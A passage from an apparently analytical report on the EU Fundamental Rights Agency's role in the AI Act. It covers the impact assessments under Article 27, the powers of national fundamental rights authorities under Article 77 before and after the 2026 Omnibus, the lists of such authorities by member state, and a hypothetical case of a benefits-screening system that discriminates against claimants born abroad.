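FRA may also have influenced the Act before its adoption. Pollicino and Monti (2026), in *The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the EU's Digital Regulation*, argue that the agency has contributed significantly to the fundamental rights framework in which EU digital law develops, although it has no regulatory powers. They reason that FRA inevitably interprets rights when it analyses case law and advises the legislature, and that legislators can adopt its interpretation. The argument is especially plausible for AI, where there is far less case law than on freedom of expression, the other field they study.

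Impact assessments are a good test of this argument because FRA asked for them early. Its 2020 study called for mandatory assessments that cover the full range of fundamental rights, before anyone uses an AI system and at regular intervals afterwards. Four years later, Article 27 of the Act included a duty to carry out impact assessments. Judging by this similarity alone, FRA appears to be a source of that article.

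The order of events weakens that inference. The Commission could draw on FRA's recommendation when it proposed the Act in April 2021, but Parliament introduced the assessment, in June 2023. The final duty is also much narrower than FRA's proposal, covering only certain deployers and uses. If FRA had influence, it was probably on members of Parliament, and the negotiations with the member states then removed part of what Parliament had added.

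The idea also had other sources. EU data protection law already required impact assessments, and the United Nations had asked companies in its 2011 principles on business and human rights to identify and reduce the harm they might cause. The Dutch government had published its own assessment for algorithms before Parliament adopted its position. Legislators could therefore have arrived at something like Article 27 without reading FRA's work. Amendments or committee papers that cite FRA would be stronger evidence of its influence than the similarity between its work and the article. The Act names FRA in Article 67(5), but only as a permanent member of the advisory forum, which is not evidence that the agency inspired Article 27.

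Pollicino and Monti base their analysis of FRA's policy impact on institutional documents and verbatim records, without interviews, and acknowledge that FRA may also have informal influence through consultations. Their method could therefore underestimate FRA's influence as easily as overestimate it. FRA's work on the template took place largely in exchanges with the AI Office during 2025, and little of its content appeared in the public record. Interviews with the officials who received FRA's comments, or successive drafts of the template, could show which parts came from FRA.

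## National oversight: FRA and the authorities that protect fundamental rights

A deployer can start using a high-risk AI system without anyone approving its impact assessment. In *Privacy Symposium Conference 2026*, a speech in Venice, FRA's director Rautio (2026) argued that such self-assessments work properly only if independent bodies with enough resources and expertise also oversee the systems. Article 77 of the AI Act gives part of this oversight to national authorities that protect fundamental rights.

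As an EU agency, FRA is not one of these authorities, and it does not supervise them or handle their cases. It can give them research and bring them together, but their effectiveness depends mainly on their own powers and budgets, and on the market surveillance authorities. In 2026 the EU legislature changed how Article 77 authorities obtain information, which made them more dependent on the market surveillance authorities.

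### Who the Article 77 authorities are

Article 77 covers public bodies that supervise or enforce obligations under EU law protecting fundamental rights. Rautio named five types: data protection authorities, equality bodies (which work against discrimination), national human rights institutions, ombuds institutions (which examine complaints, usually about public administration) and consumer protection bodies. The Austrian government's *Artificial Intelligence* page on Digital Austria also includes bodies that protect children and employees or supervise the media and elections.

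In their legal commentary *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) point out that the article's wording could cover only bodies that EU law requires, such as data protection authorities, or any public body that safeguards a right in the Charter, including consumer authorities that exist only under national law. They prefer the broader reading because it fits the Act's aim of a high level of protection.

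These bodies start with very different powers. Data protection authorities already have extensive powers of investigation under EU data protection law. The older equality directives gave equality bodies no such powers, and the commentary suggests that the Council may have added the words "including the right to non-discrimination" so that equality bodies could obtain documents too. Directives (EU) 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 have since set minimum standards for equality bodies, and member states had to put those standards into national law by June 2026.

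### Documents, tests and incident reports

An Article 77 authority can first request documents the Act requires, if it needs them to carry out its mandate. These include the technical documentation that a provider must prepare before selling a high-risk system and the logs that the system records automatically.

If the documents do not show whether someone has infringed fundamental rights law, the authority can send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request to test the system. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the requesting authority. Article 77 does not specify the kind of test. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler think this is probably an oversight, which may allow an authority to ask for any kind.

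The third entitlement concerns serious incidents, which under the Act include infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider reports such an incident to the market surveillance authority, which must then inform the Article 77 authorities. Providers have no duty to inform the Article 77 authorities directly. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler fear that these authorities' powers could remain hypothetical if they never learn of a problem. Incident reports reduce this risk only if providers recognise that their own systems have infringed someone's rights, and FRA's interviews suggest that many would not.

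### Article 77 before and after the Omnibus

The table compares the 2024 text, still on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, with the version the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026.

| | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the authority asks | Not specified, so it could go straight to the provider or deployer | The market surveillance authority |
| What it can obtain | Documentation created or maintained under the Act | Information or documentation created or maintained under the Act |
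| Systems covered | High-risk systems listed in Annex III | No such limit on access to documents |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and machine-readable format, sent electronically |
| Duties of the Article 77 authority | Tell the market surveillance authority about each request | Cooperate closely with the market surveillance authority and assist it |
| Duties of the market surveillance authority | Organise tests on request | Organise tests on request; grant access without undue delay, asking the provider or deployer for material where necessary; cooperate closely and assist |

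Market surveillance authorities and Article 77 authorities must cooperate with each other, including by exchanging information that either needs to enforce the AI Act or other EU law. The amended article sets no deadline in days for granting access and specifies no recourse for an Article 77 authority if the market surveillance authority refuses or delays.

The legislature amended the powers in Article 77 before they began to apply on 2 August 2026, so no authority ever used the original version. Authorities will have little documentation to request for some time, because the duty to document high-risk systems does not start until December 2027.

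### Does the change weaken oversight?

The legislature presents the change in the recitals to the Omnibus as a clarification that will strengthen cooperation. It adds that Article 77 authorities keep any power they have under other EU or national law to request information directly from companies and public bodies. There are also practical arguments for a single route. A provider in a country with 20 such authorities would otherwise have to deal with each one separately. An equality body may also not know who made a system or which documents exist, whereas a market surveillance authority should know and can compel a provider to hand over the documents.

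EDRi and its partners object that the Omnibus replaces direct access under the AI Act with indirect access. They expect this change to add procedural steps, delay access and weaken independent oversight, especially where police, migration authorities or other public bodies use the systems. They accept that the recital is better than a text that would have blocked existing powers, but still find the result disappointing.

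How much an authority loses depends on its other powers. A data protection authority can still demand information under data protection law, so the change is mostly an inconvenience. An equality body with weak powers under national law loses more, because the original Article 77 would have let it approach a provider directly. The objection is therefore strongest for bodies with few other powers. However, the new paragraph 1 removes a limit that Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had regretted, under which authorities could obtain documents only about certain high-risk systems. The practical gain may be small, since the Act requires much less documentation for other systems.

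The new arrangement also makes the independence of the market surveillance authority more important. In Hungary, this authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development, according to a June 2026 overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act. A Hungarian body that wants documents about a system used by another ministry may therefore have to ask a member of the same government. The Act addresses part of EDRi's concern by requiring a data protection authority or a similarly independent body to act as market surveillance authority for the most sensitive public uses, including policing and migration.

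### The national lists

Member states had to publish their lists of Article 77 authorities by 2 November 2024. Ireland did so on 31 October. Its list includes the data protection and human rights commissions, the electoral commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act*. Greece named four authorities on 12 November, as Homo Digitalis' *List of national authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024) records.

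Six months after the deadline, 25 of the 27 member states had named a total of 210 authorities, according to Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation. Italy and Hungary had not named any. *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) cites a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission was in contact with both countries and was working with member states on a consistent understanding of which bodies belong on the lists.

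Italy's delay stands out because the country was the first member state to pass a national law implementing the AI Act. Paolucci pointed out the missed deadline in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* after the Senate approved that law on 17 September 2025, when the list was more than ten months overdue. The law names the national cybersecurity agency as market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy as notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. Italy has since named its Article 77 authorities, and five were on the Commission's consolidated list by June 2026.

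All 27 member states now have a list of authorities that protect fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute's figures add up to 213 authorities. Belgium, Germany and Spain each have 20 and Austria has 19, while France has three, Slovakia and the Czech Republic have two each, and Hungary and Latvia have one each.

A country with a short list may protect rights as well as one with a long list. Latvia lists only its Ombudsman, whose office may cover many rights, and a person with a complaint may find one office easier to deal with than 20. Hungary lists only its data protection authority, so no specialist in discrimination has access under Article 77. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had warned that the vague wording could lead states to different conclusions about whom to include, and judging by the lists, it seems to have done so.

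Member states are further behind in appointing market surveillance authorities. The deadline was August 2025, but by 17 June 2026 only nine states had named both their market surveillance and notifying authorities. Six states (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither. Those six had listed 62 Article 77 authorities, so almost a third of the EU total had no market surveillance authority to ask for documents. The new route to information will not work in these states unless they appoint market surveillance authorities before the high-risk duties begin.

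### Staff, money and expertise

Many Article 77 authorities must take on their new role without extra staff or money, according to FRA's director, Rautio. She also described a fragmented system in which many bodies share the responsibilities. She is well placed to know of the problem because FRA works with these authorities regularly, but she gave no figures, so the size of the shortfall is unclear. FRA also has an interest in stronger human rights bodies, which is another reason to want budget data.

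The AI Act requires member states to give market surveillance and notifying authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, but Article 77 contains no equivalent duty for the authorities that protect fundamental rights. An equality body may therefore have to read the technical documentation of a machine learning system with the same staff who handle discrimination complaints.

Research on particular types of authority supports Rautio's concern. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler cite a 2020 FRA report in which the agency found that national human rights institutions might need more expertise to handle complaints about AI, and closer collaboration with other bodies. They also cite research showing that equality bodies vary greatly in structure and powers, and that some lack essential tools. Some bodies were better prepared. The Swedish Equality Ombudsman could already obtain information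 about AI, and the Dutch human rights institution had made digitalisation a core topic of its 2020–2023 strategy.

Data protection authorities probably have the most relevant experience, but they too are short of resources. FRA's *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (2026) presents an October report on how police, prosecutors and these authorities apply EU rules on personal data in law enforcement. FRA found that all three need clearer guidance, training and more resources. The report covers data protection law, not the AI Act, but in many countries data protection authorities will also have to examine AI systems that the police use.

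### What FRA can do for them

FRA's research can help an authority decide what to look for. For example, an equality body that has never examined an AI system could start by checking how far the deployer relies on human review.

FRA can also introduce authorities to others that face the same problems, as it has done in other fields. In June 2026, it helped organise a meeting on the national bodies that will monitor fundamental rights under the EU's migration and asylum pact, together with the network of national human rights institutions, Frontex's fundamental rights office and the Council of Europe (FRA, 2026). Such meetings could be particularly useful for AI because equality bodies, human rights institutions and data protection authorities each have their own European network, while the Article 77 lists include all three and many other bodies.

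Rautio announced a meeting of this kind in her April speech, saying that FRA would host many Article 77 bodies at its Vienna premises in the autumn to discuss the challenges ahead and share new ways of carrying out their role. FRA (2026) similarly said the meeting would cover oversight challenges and best practices. There appears to be no public account of the meeting as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether it took place or what came of it. FRA may have held it without publishing anything, perhaps so that the authorities could speak freely about their difficulties.

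### An example: screening benefit claims

Suppose that in 2028 a national benefits office introduces a new AI system to assess claims for housing benefit. The system marks some claims for extra checks, which delay payment. Its developer trained it on past investigations, which had focused on districts where many immigrants live, so it marks claims from people born abroad more often than similar claims from others. (The date matters. If the system had been on the market before December 2027, the provider and the office could have had until August 2030 to comply, under the transitional rule for public authorities that EDRi describes.)

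Before using the system, the office completes the fundamental rights impact assessment. It identifies people with disabilities as a group at risk but overlooks people born abroad, and it describes the caseworker's review as the main safeguard. It then sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority. FRA helped the AI Office develop the template and may have advised on the technical standards that the provider followed, but it does not receive or check the office's assessment.

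A woman born abroad waits three months for her money. The office must tell her that it uses the system, and if the resulting decision significantly affects her, Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role. Kolman (2025) lists this right among the Act's remedies, along with the Article 85 right to complain to the market surveillance authority. She can also go to the equality body or challenge the decision in court under national law. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler expect people in her position to face a confusing range of authorities and procedures. FRA has no role at this stage because it cannot take up complaints.

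The equality body suspects discrimination and asks the market surveillance authority for the impact assessment and the technical documentation. The authority already has the assessment but has to request the technical documentation from the provider. The documents show that the provider measured the system's overall accuracy but did not compare results by place of birth. FRA has no access to these files, although its published research may have helped the equality body decide what to ask for.

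Since the documents are inconclusive, the equality body asks for a test. The market surveillance authority runs 1,000 fictional claims through the system twice, changing only the applicant's place of birth. The system marks 80 claims when the applicant was born in the country and 190 when she was born abroad. This is strong evidence that place of birth affects the result. The equality body must still decide whether the difference is unlawful discrimination. FRA has no role in the test or in that decision.

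The market surveillance authority evaluates the system under Article 79 and must cooperate with the equality body because fundamental rights are at risk. If the authority finds that the system breaches the AI Act, it can order the provider or the office to correct it, or have it withdrawn from the market. Even if the system complies with the Act, Article 82 allows the authority to require measures against the remaining risk after consulting the equality body. Neither the equality body nor FRA can issue a corrective order under the Act. Such an order applies to the system and does not decide the woman's claim, so she may still need to appeal to get her money.

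FRA could later use the case, for example to show the people drafting technical standards why providers should compare error rates between groups, but it would first have to learn of the case. Article 78 requires the authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warn that this may prevent the authorities from sharing important findings with civil society. It could also prevent them from sharing the file with FRA, which would then have to rely on what they publish or are free to discuss at a meeting such as the one planned for Vienna.
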